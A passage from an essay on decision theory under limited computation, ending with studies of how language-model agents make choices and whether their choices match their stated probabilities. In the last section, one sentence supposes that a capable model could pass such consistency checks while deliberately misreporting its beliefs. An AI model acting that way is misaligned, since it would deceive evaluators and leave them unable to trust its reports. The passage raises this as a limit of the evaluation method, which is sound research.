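Savage's agent avoids this because Savage's postulates imply that utility is bounded above and below, but someone still has to choose the bounds. If the upper bound is a million units, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best possible outcome adds 1,000 units to an act's expected utility and may outweigh everything else the agent cares about. If the upper bound is 1,000 units, the same chance adds only 1 unit.

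### What an approximation approximates

An approximation requires a correct answer and some way to bound or estimate the distance from it. For Kwisthout (2015), a crucial question is what it means for an algorithm to approximate a problem. Computer scientists usually mean that its answer scores nearly as high as the best answer, but the two answers can be quite different. Suppose the most probable explanation of a dry well is a broken pump, at 30%, followed by a drought, at 29%. By this standard, "drought" is an excellent approximation, but a villager who relies on it won't fix the pump. For someone choosing an act, the useful standard is whether the act's expected utility is close to the best available.

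An agent can sometimes get close to the best act without calculating any probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, a blog post from a research group at Princeton, notes that one can quickly draw samples from some distributions whose probabilities are hard to calculate. The agent can estimate an act's expected utility by averaging over the samples. If the utilities have known bounds, it can work out how many samples it needs for a given accuracy. But a small sample can mislead. If the cook's risk of illness is 1 in 1,000, 500 simulated breakfasts have a 61% chance of including no illness.

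A finite table or a given network has a correct answer, even if nobody can calculate it in time. Laskey's forecaster also has a definite target to approximate, the weighted mixture of all her models. In other cases the target is less clear. An entrepreneur has one if she means that her business plan approximates the best plan according to her spreadsheet, but perhaps not if she means the best plan according to a complete description of the world. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, argues that on a reasonable understanding of approximation, the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality is simply mistaken.

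### Deciding how long to think

If a calculation is slow, the villagers must also decide when to stop. Suppose another hour of work would lower the villagers' utility by 0.2 units, and they estimate a 10% chance that it would change their decision and gain them 3 units. The expected gain is 0.3 units, which is more than the 0.2 they would lose, so they should keep working. But the 10% and the 3 are rough estimates. Checking them would also take time, so the villagers would have to decide whether checking was worthwhile, and so on without end.

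The statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality, which ignores the time and effort that thinking takes, from type II rationality, which takes them into account. Type II rationality is the right aim, but it doesn't stop the regress, because deciding how much to think also takes thought. In practice, people stop it with a rule they don't examine, such as spending a day on a decision of this size.

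One such rule is to accept the first act that is good enough. Ortega and colleagues simulated a version of this with a million possible acts, whose utilities are the squares of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their agent draws acts at random and decides, partly by chance, whether to accept each one. If it instead accepted any act with a utility of at least 0.81, one act in ten would qualify, so it would need about ten draws on average, even if there were a billion acts. The agent must still evaluate each act it draws, which Ortega and colleagues assume takes a fixed amount of time.

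Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by evaluating programs instead of acts. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better on average in its environment. For example, suppose a machine can run one of three programs to sort parcels:

| Program | Value of its decisions | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
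| Answers in a second | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Answers in a minute | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Answers in an hour | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The machine should run the second program, although the third makes better decisions. The program doesn't have to work out how long to deliberate, because its design already determines that. Russell and Subramanian also suspect that a simple design that would be perfectly rational on an infinitely fast machine may be a poor starting point for designing a program for a real machine.

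The definition gives limited agents an achievable goal, because the best of a finite set of programs exists and the machine can run it. But someone has to find that program. A machine with one kilobyte of memory can hold 2^8,192 different programs, and the designer needs to know the environment and the utilities to compare them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes this approach as moving the decision problem from the agent to its designer.

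### Learning to choose without knowing all of logic

The standard theory also assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Someone who hasn't tried to factorise 2,021 might give it a 30% chance of being prime. But 2,021 is 43 × 47, so the laws of probability require her to give it a 0% chance. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes more generally that estimates made with limited computing can't be expected to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

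Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π (0 or 1). Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit and then choose. If that would take too long, the sensible choice is surely the 0.6, since to anyone who can't predict the digit, 0 and 1 are equally likely and the expected payment is only 0.5.

Their theory justifies this choice for an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a collection of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and forecasts a reward. The agent must meet two requirements:

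- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps forecasting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the forecasts by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new binary digit of π and a varying sure payment x. One hypothesis always recommends x and forecasts x. Its forecasts are always right, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and forecasts 0.49. The digits average 0.5, so if nothing the agent can compute predicts them, this hypothesis does better than it forecasts, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 or any other forecast below 0.5. The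 agent's rewards must match these estimates, which is possible only if it takes the digit when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above 0.5, apart from a vanishing share of mistakes.

The theory also covers a puzzle that no amount of computing power would solve. An agent can choose a certain 0.5, or an option that gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 0.5 in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical truths would know which option it would choose, and would then do better by choosing the other, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two requirements learns that the second option gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it, and settles on the first.

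Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can meet both requirements, using only slightly more time than the hypotheses are allowed. Their algorithm holds an auction before each decision. The hypothesis with the highest bid determines the choice, pays an amount equal to the reward it forecast, and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that forecast too much run out of money, but a small allowance lets the algorithm test them again later.

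However, the theory guarantees good choices only in the long run. An agent that meets its requirements could bet foolishly on its first thousand digits, so the theory doesn't help the villagers, who will decide about their well only once. The agent also aims only for the reward from its present decision, not for later effects. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best way for an agent to use, for example, ten hours of computing on whatever problem it faces.

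### The optimiser's curse

Most agents will have to work with estimates of expected utility that contain errors. Even if these errors are zero on average, choosing the act with the highest estimate introduces a bias. Suppose three acts are each worth exactly 0, and the agent estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation, or standard error, is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 3 ÷ (2√π), or about 0.85. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It gets worse as the agent considers more acts:

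| Number of acts, each worth 0 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The agent will be disappointed with its choice, but loses nothing if all the acts are equally worthless. It loses if it could also have chosen a familiar act that it knows to be worth 0.5. With three worthless acts, at least one will have an estimate above 0.5 about 67% of the time, and the agent will then choose one of them over the familiar act.

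It can correct for this if it knows how much the true values of such acts usually vary. Suppose they are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then divides each estimate by 1 plus the square of its standard error. An act with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of 2 falls to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. One with an estimate of 2 and a standard error of 0.5 falls only to 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6, and is now the better choice. If all the standard errors had been equal, the estimates would have shrunk by the same factor and kept their order.

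Errors don't always change the decision. If every estimate is within e of the true value, and the highest estimate exceeds the next by more than 2e, the agent has found the best act. In the original omelette table, the bowl scored 9.5 and the saucer 8.9, so the cook could have been wrong by almost 0.3 about each and still been right to use the bowl. If the lead is smaller than 2e, the chosen act is at most 2e worse than the best one. Errors that shift every act's estimate by the same amount don't change the choice.

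When errors have no fixed limit, the agent can make a mistake unlikely but can't rule it out. If one act is better than another by 1 unit and both estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1, the agent will choose the worse act about 24% of the time. With a true difference of 3 units, that falls to about 2%. More computing power helps if the agent uses it to make its estimates more accurate. If the agent only considers more acts with the same standard error, the gap between what it expects and what it gets will usually grow.

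## Are probabilities given an act well defined?

An estimate of the probability of an outcome given an act can be wrong only if that probability has a correct value. The value can't always be read off past cases, although it may seem that it can. Suppose a doctor diagnosed an illness in 90% of the people who came to a village clinic last month, and in nobody who stayed at home. Someone who treated those figures as the probabilities of illness given each act would avoid the clinic in order to stay well.

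Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making*, take this example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They distinguish P(c given a), the probability of a consequence c in cases where someone observes the act a, from P(c given do(a)), its probability when someone intervenes to make a happen. Records supply the first number but don't determine the second. The same joint probabilities can be written in two ways,

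P(a and t) = P(a given t) × P(t) = P(t given a) × P(a),

so they fit a story in which a causes t as well as one in which t causes a.

### The smoking lesion

The standard example of the difference is the smoking lesion. In reality smoking causes lung cancer, but the example supposes that it doesn't, and that a genetic lesion makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. These illustrative figures describe 1,000 people:

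| | Lesion | No lesion | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 400, of whom 240 get cancer | 100, of whom 10 get cancer | 500, of whom 250 get cancer |
| Non-smokers | 100, of whom 60 get cancer | 400, of whom 40 get cancer | 500, of whom 100 get cancer |

The chance of cancer is 60% with the lesion and 10% without it, whether or not a person smokes. A woman who doesn't know if she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. She values smoking at 10 and cancer at −100.

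Evidential decision theory follows Jeffrey and treats her act as news, using ordinary conditional probability:

V(A) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o given A) × u(o).

Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about:

U(A) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o given do(A)) × u(o).

Smoking doesn't affect her genes, so the second formula keeps her chance of having the lesion at 50% for both acts. Her chance of cancer is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 either way.

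| | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer if she smokes | 50% | 35% |
| Chance of cancer if she doesn't | 20% | 35% |
| Expected utility of smoking | 10 − 50 = −40 | 10 − 35 = −25 |
| Expected utility of not smoking | −20 | −35 |
| Recommendation | don't smoke | smoke |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the case for the causal answer is that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome, not merely evidence of one. Not smoking would be a good sign about her genes, but it wouldn't improve them. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a course chapter, says however that the evidential theory has the advantage of not needing the notion of a cause, which Bertrand Russell wanted to drop from philosophy.

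### How much of the disagreement is about specification

The two columns look like rival rules applied to one problem. But small additions to the description can make them agree.

The lesion must influence people's choices somehow, most obviously by giving them an urge to smoke. Suppose the woman notices this urge, 80% of people with the urge have the lesion, and among people with the urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't. Her chance of cancer is now 50% whether or not she smokes. Smoking scores −40 and abstaining −50 under both theories, so smoking is the better choice under both. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. A forum post, *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, concludes that smoking gives the agent evidence about the lesion only if she can't fully introspect. Whether the theories disagree therefore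 depends on whether the problem specifies her urge and what she knows about it.

The causal theory needs an addition of its own, because somebody has to supply the causal story. If the woman has only the totals for smokers and non-smokers, she can't exclude the possibility that smoking causes the extra cancers. In that case smoking would score −40 and abstaining −20. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues prove a version of Savage's theorem for an agent in this position, who spreads her belief over several causal models and averages their recommendations. If she gives the lesion story a probability q, smoking is better than abstaining by

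10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20,

which is positive only when q is above two thirds. At q = 0.5 she shouldn't smoke, and she can reach that answer without giving up causal decision theory.

### Whether the agent could be in the problem

The statistics also have to be true of the person who relies on them. In *Coherent Care*, Abram Demski argues that a causal decision theorist can't consistently face the smoking lesion problem. If she knows she follows the theory, she knows that she and everyone else who follows it will smoke. Half of those smokers have the lesion, not 80%, so she must doubt either the statistics or that they apply to her.

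Demski thinks the usual way of writing down a decision hides this. What many philosophers call a decision problem he calls a decision-point, which consists of an agent's beliefs and utilities plus a list of available acts. The smoking lesion is a valid decision-point, since the woman's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Demski defines a decision procedure as a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. He defines a decision problem as a function, possibly random, that takes a decision procedure and returns a history of what happened, together with its utility. A decision problem can run the procedure on several decision-points, but it can't depend on the procedure's code in any other way.

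With this definition, one can run the problem and compare the agent's beliefs with the results. A thousand causal decision theorists would all smoke, and 350 of them would get cancer, although the problem told each of them that half of all smokers do. Demski offers two ways to require that beliefs be accurate:

- **Observation calibration:** the agent's beliefs at each choice must equal the true probabilities given what it has observed, when the procedure in question is the one making the choices. Observations that have no chance of occurring are exempt.
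- **Subjective-state calibration:** on all the occasions when the procedure receives a certain set of beliefs, those beliefs must match how often things are true on those occasions.

If everyone smokes, the chance of cancer given not smoking is zero divided by zero, so the evidential formula has no value. One repair Demski likes is a "trembling hand", a small chance that the agent takes each of the other acts by mistake. If everyone makes such a mistake 1% of the time regardless of their genes, smokers and non-smokers both have a 35% chance of cancer, and evidential decision theory recommends smoking too.

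This doesn't resolve every version of the disagreement. Suppose everyone follows evidential decision theory and means to abstain, but 4% of people with the lesion smoke by mistake, compared with 1% of people without it. Then 80% of smokers have the lesion. Smoking scores −40 and abstaining about −35, so the evidential theorists keep abstaining, and their beliefs are accurate. Causal decision theorists with the same genes would smoke and average about −25. So the two theories disagree on a calibrated problem, and the causal one does better, but only because the lesion affects the agents' slips and not their reasoning.

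David Lewis, who developed a leading version of causal decision theory, saw no need for calibration. In a passage Demski quotes, Lewis accepts that the tickle defence shows that fully rational agents don't face problems like these, at least if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also cover partly rational agents, including whether their methods lead them to the right choices. Demski attributes this to a view of decision theory as advice. Someone designing an agent, by contrast, has no reason to make it only partly rational.

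Lewis's question makes sense for most people. The woman at the clinic has probably never asked herself which decision theory she follows, or how closely she resembles the people in the study. Demski also admits that agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances and that Bayesian updating may not correct them. In the long run, he would replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn. His argument matters most when someone uses a puzzle to show that one theory beats another, because a bad result counts for little against a theory if nobody who follows it could get that result.

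### Choosing a policy before looking

One of Demski's two conditions can hold without the other, as in a puzzle called transparent Newcomb. A being that predicts choices extremely well puts, say, $100 in a small transparent box. It puts $1,000 in a large transparent box only if it predicts that the agent would take just the large box if she saw it full. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, an agent who sees two full boxes should take both, since that gets her another $100. The predictor expects an agent who follows either theory to do this, so it leaves the large box empty and she gets only $100.

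Updateless decision theory evaluates policies instead of single acts. A policy specifies an act for every observation the agent might make. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, calculated with the probabilities she had before observing anything. The policy of leaving the small box earns $1,000, so she follows it even when she can see that both boxes are full.

Observation calibration permits this puzzle, because an agent who takes both boxes has no chance of really seeing the large one full. Subjective-state calibration is stricter. The predictor has to work out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and an agent who exists only in that calculation must not be certain that the box is real. If an agent who sees a full box allows for the possibility that she is in the calculation, leaving the small box loses $100 if the scene is real and gains her real counterpart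 $900 if it isn't. Even without an updateless theory, she should leave the small box if she thinks the chance that she is in the calculation is above 10%.

Demski leans towards observation calibration because it covers more problems, and by that standard updateless decision theory does best. However, he notes that the theory needs probabilities from before the agent observed anything, and a decision-point contains only her present beliefs. So the procedure must supply its own prior, and it isn't clear, for example, which mathematical truths that prior should include.

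### An agent that can prove what it will do

The predictor has to reason about the agent, so the agent's choice makes a difference in two places. More generally, an agent is part of the world it reasons about, and a sufficiently complete description of that world includes the agent's own decision procedure. A program that knows its own code may be able to prove which act it will take, and then it has trouble working out what would happen if it took another.

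In the usual example, a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and a program may take one. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $5, I get $5", and takes whichever bill has the higher proven payoff. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the program takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars" are both true.

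Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." The program can go wrong as follows:

1. Suppose it finds a proof of S before any other relevant proof. It compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, which makes the first half of S true. It doesn't take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can establish this by reasoning about its own code.
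4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system able to prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S.
5. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Whether this happens depends on the order in which the program searches. The example is disturbing because everything the program proves is true, yet it proves the wrong kind of conditional for making a choice.

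One repair, called playing chicken with the universe, is to have the program immediately take any act it proves it won't take. As long as its reasoning is sound, it will never find such a proof. The program can prove from the description of the table that taking the $10 would get it $10. If it also proved S, the two results together would prove that it won't take the $10. So a program that searches thoroughly enough can't find a proof of S, and it takes the $10.

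The rule works here, but it doesn't settle in general what to suppose about an act that the description of the world rules out. Some theorists would erase the part of the description that determines the agent's choice, so that several acts are consistent with what remains. But someone must decide what to erase, and in transparent Newcomb, erasing too much would remove the connection between the agent and the predictor.

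Probabilities given an act have the same problem. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no probability for anything given that it takes the $10. An agent that is nearly certain does have such probabilities, but little evidence for them, because it has seldom taken the $10. *Coherent Care* points out that an unlucky prior can keep such an agent from ever trying a good act, just as a badly chosen programming language can keep AIXI from trying one. Occasional random trials help if the world responds to them as it would to a deliberate choice, but a predictor who studies the agent's intentions might respond differently.

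### Finding out what depends on the act

In most puzzles, the agent is told how the outcome depends on the act. Vladimir Nesov, who has worked on updateless decision theory, has remarked that this assumes a solution to the problem the theory is meant to solve, which is to find that dependence.

Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. We can describe the situation as a function of the first program's act, with the second program's act as a fixed unknown. Refusing is then better by 1 whatever the second program does. Or we can include the fact that both programs run the same code, so their acts always match. Cooperating then gives 3 and refusing gives 1. Each function determines which act is better, so the only dispute is about which function describes the situation. The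 code that runs the game doesn't settle this, because nothing in it is marked as the input "my act".

*Counterfactuals*, a forum essay on the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, suggests considering the purpose of each connection. A predictor exists to predict the agent's decisions, so if we suppose a different decision but keep the prediction fixed, Newcomb's problem no longer seems to make sense. The smoking problem still does, because a lesion that no longer affects smoking can still cause cancer. This approach fits most people's intuitions about the two cases, but it relies on a reader's judgement about the point of a story, which an agent given only computer code would lack.

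In the computer scientist Wei Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, a component called mathematical intuition is meant to find the dependence by assigning probabilities to the ways the world's program could run, supposing the agent's code returns a certain answer. Dai didn't specify how this component works. Versions that use logic replace it with a search for proofs, which brings back the problem of the $5 bill. Updateless decision theory thus specifies how to use probabilities given an act, but nobody has fully specified the component that does the hardest part of finding them.

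### Whether there is a fact about the act not taken

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there is often no truth about what an unperformed act would have led to. He is criticizing the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but his argument also applies to any decision table that gives each act a definite outcome.

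Suppose you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. Hájek thinks it laughable to insist that if you had gone to the pub, the next coin toss would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, because it might have landed either way. He calls both claims false. Robert Stalnaker, whose selection function Bjorndahl and Halpern borrowed, would call them indeterminate.

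Even if the laws of nature are deterministic, "you go to the pub" doesn't determine what happens next. It leaves open the millisecond at which you arrive, and differences that small can alter the rest of history, as with the drive across town. We could specify the millisecond, but you can't choose to arrive at an exact millisecond. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. Even a complete description of your movements would leave out the state of the rest of the world, which also helps to determine what follows.

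Some philosophers reply that there are basic facts about what would have happened, even though nobody can discover them. Hájek objects that this view requires an entire future for every supposition anyone could make. We can check a prediction about a coin by tossing it, but nothing that ever happens could make it true that an untossed coin would have landed heads.

He avoids this problem by using probabilities. If a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a fair coin, it isn't true beforehand that billions would die, but a 50% chance of it is enough to condemn the act. There are chances of various consequences given an act even if nobody performs it and it therefore has no actual consequences. Chances are also far less sensitive to detail than outcomes are. If you drop balls through a board of pegs, you can't predict where any one ball will land, but you can be almost certain that moving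 the release point to the left will move the pile to the left. To choose between two acts, you need only know which has the higher expected value. Someone who is suspicious of objective chances can use degrees of belief instead, though these may be too imprecise to rank every pair of acts.

This reply seems right, and it favours formulas that attach probabilities to outcomes over tables like the vaccine official's, whose states fix the outcome of every act. But it doesn't settle the smoker's problem. She already has the lesion or doesn't when she chooses, so her objective chance of cancer is 60% or 10% whatever she does, and smoking is better by 10 in both cases. But she doesn't know which chance is hers. If she averages the two using her present belief about the lesion, she gets 35% for both acts, whereas if she uses what she would believe after learning which act she had chosen, she gets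 50% for smoking and 20% for not smoking. Choosing between causal and evidential decision theory then means choosing which of these beliefs to use.

### What more data or computing would settle

More data would help the smoker only if it were the right kind. Suppose she has just the totals, in which half the people smoked and half of those got cancer. If everyone had smoked, the actual smokers would still have contributed 25 percentage points to the cancer rate, and the others could have added anything from 0 to 50. The chance of cancer if everyone smoked is therefore between 25% and 75%. The same reasoning gives 10% to 60% if nobody smoked. The ranges overlap, so the totals don't show whether smoking raises or lowers the risk, and more records with the same proportions wouldn't narrow either range. *Personalized Patient Care Under Uncertainty* (2024), a set of lecture slides, notes that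 research may support only bounds on a probability, even with large samples. According to the slides, when neither of two treatments can be ruled out as inferior, there are only various reasonable ways to choose.

A trial that assigned people at random to smoke or not would narrow the ranges, if it could be run ethically. It would find cancer in 35% of each group if the lesion story were true, and in 50% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers if smoking were the cause. The trial wouldn't settle the disagreement between causal and evidential theorists, because they already accept every number in the table of 1,000 people and disagree about which ones to use. A genetic test would help this smoker more. Once she knows whether she has the lesion, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and smoking is permissible under both theories.

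Extra computing power would help an agent that had a predictor's code trace how that code depends on its own. It wouldn't fix the program with the two bills, because Löb's theorem applies however long the program searches for proofs, and an agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would be certain of its own choice from the start. A designer still has to choose a rule for how that program supposes something it can prove false, and a prior for updateless decision theory.

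## What AI systems do with specified and unspecified problems

Many designers of AI systems must choose how much of a problem to write down for the system and how much to leave to it. A phone company's support agent, for example, can look up an account, ask the customer to check a setting, fix a fault or pass the customer to a person. If the agent runs on a language model, a program that answers in words after being trained on large amounts of text, it usually makes each choice afresh from the conversation so far. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) instead write the choices down as one decision problem, solve it once and reuse the solution.

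### A support agent with its table filled in

Their decision problem is a Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices. It specifies the states the agent can be in, the moves available in each state, the cost of each move, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the move. A state here is the agent's own situation, such as which checks remain, so the agent's moves can change it. The past can affect the probabilities only through what the present state records. Given this description, standard algorithms find the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

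Vatsa and Eiers illustrate their method with customers who can't send picture messages:

1. Simple rules read each past conversation and keep only the facts that matter for the next move: the kind of problem, whether the agent has fixed it, what might block a fix, and which checks are left.
2. Counting past cases gives the probability of each fault. The cost of a check is the number of turns it takes the customer.
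3. An algorithm solves the problem. Here it puts the checks in order of probability per turn.
4. A controller runs the solution. It reads each new message, updates the state and sends the next move. If no rule can read a message, the language model writes the reply.

| Check | Share of past customers with this fault | Turns | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling abroad with roaming off | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
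| Airplane mode on | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Phone limited to an old network | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

For the eight past customers in this example, the order in the table takes 21 turns in total, and the other five orders each take 22 to 30.

The full version has 14 checks. Vatsa and Eiers tested it on a public benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The controller solved 90 of 114 tasks (79%) with no language model on the agent's side. On another 114 tasks, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 (29%) on its own and 109 (96%) with an improved controller, which also cut calls to the model by 93%. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model from Anthropic, solved 110 of the same tasks on its own and 112 with the controller.

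Finding the best order contributed almost nothing to this improvement. In the first of those tests, Qwen with the controller solved 102 tasks using the calculated order, 103 using the order in the benchmark's troubleshooting guide, and 97 using a random order. In 73 of its 81 failures on the second set, Qwen passed the customer to a person while there were still useful steps to try. The controller did better mainly because it worked through a complete list of checks taken from the guide. It also raised Qwen's score from 22 to 42 out of 60 on types of fault that never appeared in the training data, because the guide included a check for them.

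The list also limited the controller. The policy was supposed to reduce the number of turns customers needed, but they sent an average of 31.5 messages with the controller, compared with 28.2 with Opus alone, because the controller asks for one check per message. An algorithm can only minimise turns over the moves on its list, while Opus could also use others. Vatsa and Eiers acknowledge that only the language model can invent a new move.

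This matters more when most of the work can't be listed as possible moves. The method was also tried on an agent that repairs faults in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. The controller's state determined what to do on only 15–22% of the agent's turns, compared with 98% of Opus's turns in phone support. The agent succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts with the controller and 14 without it, which is not a significant difference. It also succeeded in 19 with a simple rule that stopped it at its first passing test. The hard part of a repair is writing the new code, and nobody can list every possible piece of code as a move, just as the entrepreneur can't list every possible business plan.

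### Choosing the states and the costs

The rules that assign conversations to states create a small world. Savage had no criterion for choosing one, but Vatsa and Eiers prove a limit on the loss from a given choice. Suppose that, for any move, the lowest expected cost of finishing after that move differs by at most ε between conversations grouped into the same state. Then a policy that picks the best move on average for each group adds at most 2ε per decision to the cost of an ideal policy. If ε is 0.1 turns and a conversation has ten decisions, the loss is at most 2 turns.

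Calculating ε, however, requires the ideal cost of finishing from every possible conversation, and finding those costs means solving the larger problem that the grouping was meant to avoid. Savage's comparison between a small world and the grand world had the same drawback. For practical use, Vatsa and Eiers suggest splitting a state when its conversations keep needing different moves, and merging two states when their conversations always need the same ones. They leave open how to find the best set of states.

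The researchers measured how often their list of states would prove incomplete, which is rarely done for a catch-all. In 1,721 training conversations, the controller's rules recorded 69 different states, and none of the last 179 conversations added one. If future conversations resemble past ones, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 179, or 1.7%, will reach a new state. In the tests, 2 of 965 did. But these figures count only novelty that the rules can register. A phone with a previously unseen fault still produces a familiar state, because the state records the remaining checks, not the fault.

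The time assigned to each outcome is also a matter of judgement. In another test by Vatsa and Eiers, a controller decides what to do when new software fails an automatic check, which may reveal a real fault or a passing glitch. They assume that ignoring a real fault loses two hours of a developer's time, undoing a good change loses one hour, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour. If b is the probability of a real fault, ignoring the failure loses 2b hours on average and undoing the change loses 1 − b, so asking a person is best when b is between 0.125 and 0.75. Estimating b at 0.3 when it is really 0.5 doesn't change the decision, but estimating it at 0.8 when it is really 0.7 leads the controller to undo the change when it should ask. If a missed fault lost four hours instead of two, the lower threshold would fall to 0.0625.

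Solving this problem carefully had no clear benefit. On 169 failures with known results, the controller cost $14.16 per failure. A rule that reran the check once and then asked a person cost $13.23, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Good estimates and worse choices

In most of these tests nobody knows the true probabilities, so Vatsa and Eiers also built a simulated coding job with known probabilities. It has 46 states, and each move takes some number of minutes. A language model read a one-page description and estimated the probabilities of each move's results. An algorithm then solved the problem twice, once with those estimates and once with the true probabilities. Separately, models chose a move in each state themselves.

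| How the moves were chosen | Expected minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Algorithm with the true probabilities | 29.94 |
| Algorithm with the model's estimates | 29.94 |
| Model's own choice after reasoning | 32.21 |
| Model's own quick choice | 32.96 |

Decisions based on the model's estimates were therefore as good as those based on the true probabilities, but the model's own quick choices took about 10% longer. Those quick choices matched the algorithm's in 54% of states, and its choices after reasoning matched in 59%.

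Several features of the test limit what it can show. Claude wrote the simulated world, including its probabilities, so the probabilities may have been unusually easy for the Claude models to estimate. The estimates and the quick choices came from Claude Opus 5.5, but the reasoned choices came from the older Opus 5, which may exaggerate the gap between estimating and reasoning. The list of states was also designed to be sufficient. Vatsa and Eiers say the experiment shows what a model does with a well-posed problem, not how well a problem can be posed.

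The description of the problem mattered even here. Some facts in the simulation are hidden from the agent, and the algorithm in the table ignores them. An algorithm that kept probabilities for the hidden facts took 27.9 minutes, about 2 minutes less than the one in the table. That is nearly as much time as the table's algorithm saved over the model's reasoned choices.

### Testing whether choices fit stated beliefs

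A model can estimate well and still choose badly, either because it fails to act on its estimates or because its choices follow some other set of beliefs and values. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 try to distinguish these two explanations by asking a model for both a probability and a choice about the same case.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models contracts to write short programs. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, could accept or decline each one, and learned the result of each one it accepted. They ran 512 sequences and picked the tasks so that each model could do half of them. They supplied the acts, outcomes and payoffs, and left the model to estimate its chance of success.

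All the models were overconfident, and remained so after repeated failures. Their choices were still roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given their own estimates and a utility function fitted to those choices. On a single contract, a fitted utility function does little more than set the chance of success above which an agent should accept. This threshold is 75% for an agent that minds losing a dollar three times as much as it likes winning one, and 50% for an agent that minds losing as much as it likes winning. Either agent can choose consistently and still lose money if it overestimates its chance of success.

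Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, but it could also mean that the model didn't base its choices on the chances it stated. The test can't easily distinguish these explanations because it fits the utilities to the same choices.

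A second experiment avoids this problem by assuming no particular utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave four models medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. In one conversation they asked for the probability of a condition. In another, with the same evidence, they asked the model to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then checked two things that should hold for any agent who roughly maximises expected utility and really holds the stated belief:

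- Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's choice should not help to predict who is ill. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its choices contain information that the 30% left out.
- As the stated probability rises, the model should move towards acts that are better if the patient is ill.

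All 16 combinations of model and illness failed the first check, mostly by a small margin. Knowing the model's choice reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5–6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Nine of the 16 clearly passed the second check, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one failed. The stated probabilities therefore partly explain what the models chose. Yamin and colleagues add that a capable model could pass both checks while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

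They also asked the models for the same probability in two ways, once directly and once by dividing the patients into groups. The overall chance of illness should equal the average of the chances in each group, weighted by the chance that a patient belongs to that group. The models often broke this rule, as the woman with the job offer did when she examined the commute. If a model's answer depends on whether someone asks about the groups, whoever chooses the groups influences the decision.

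### Whether a model can say what it values

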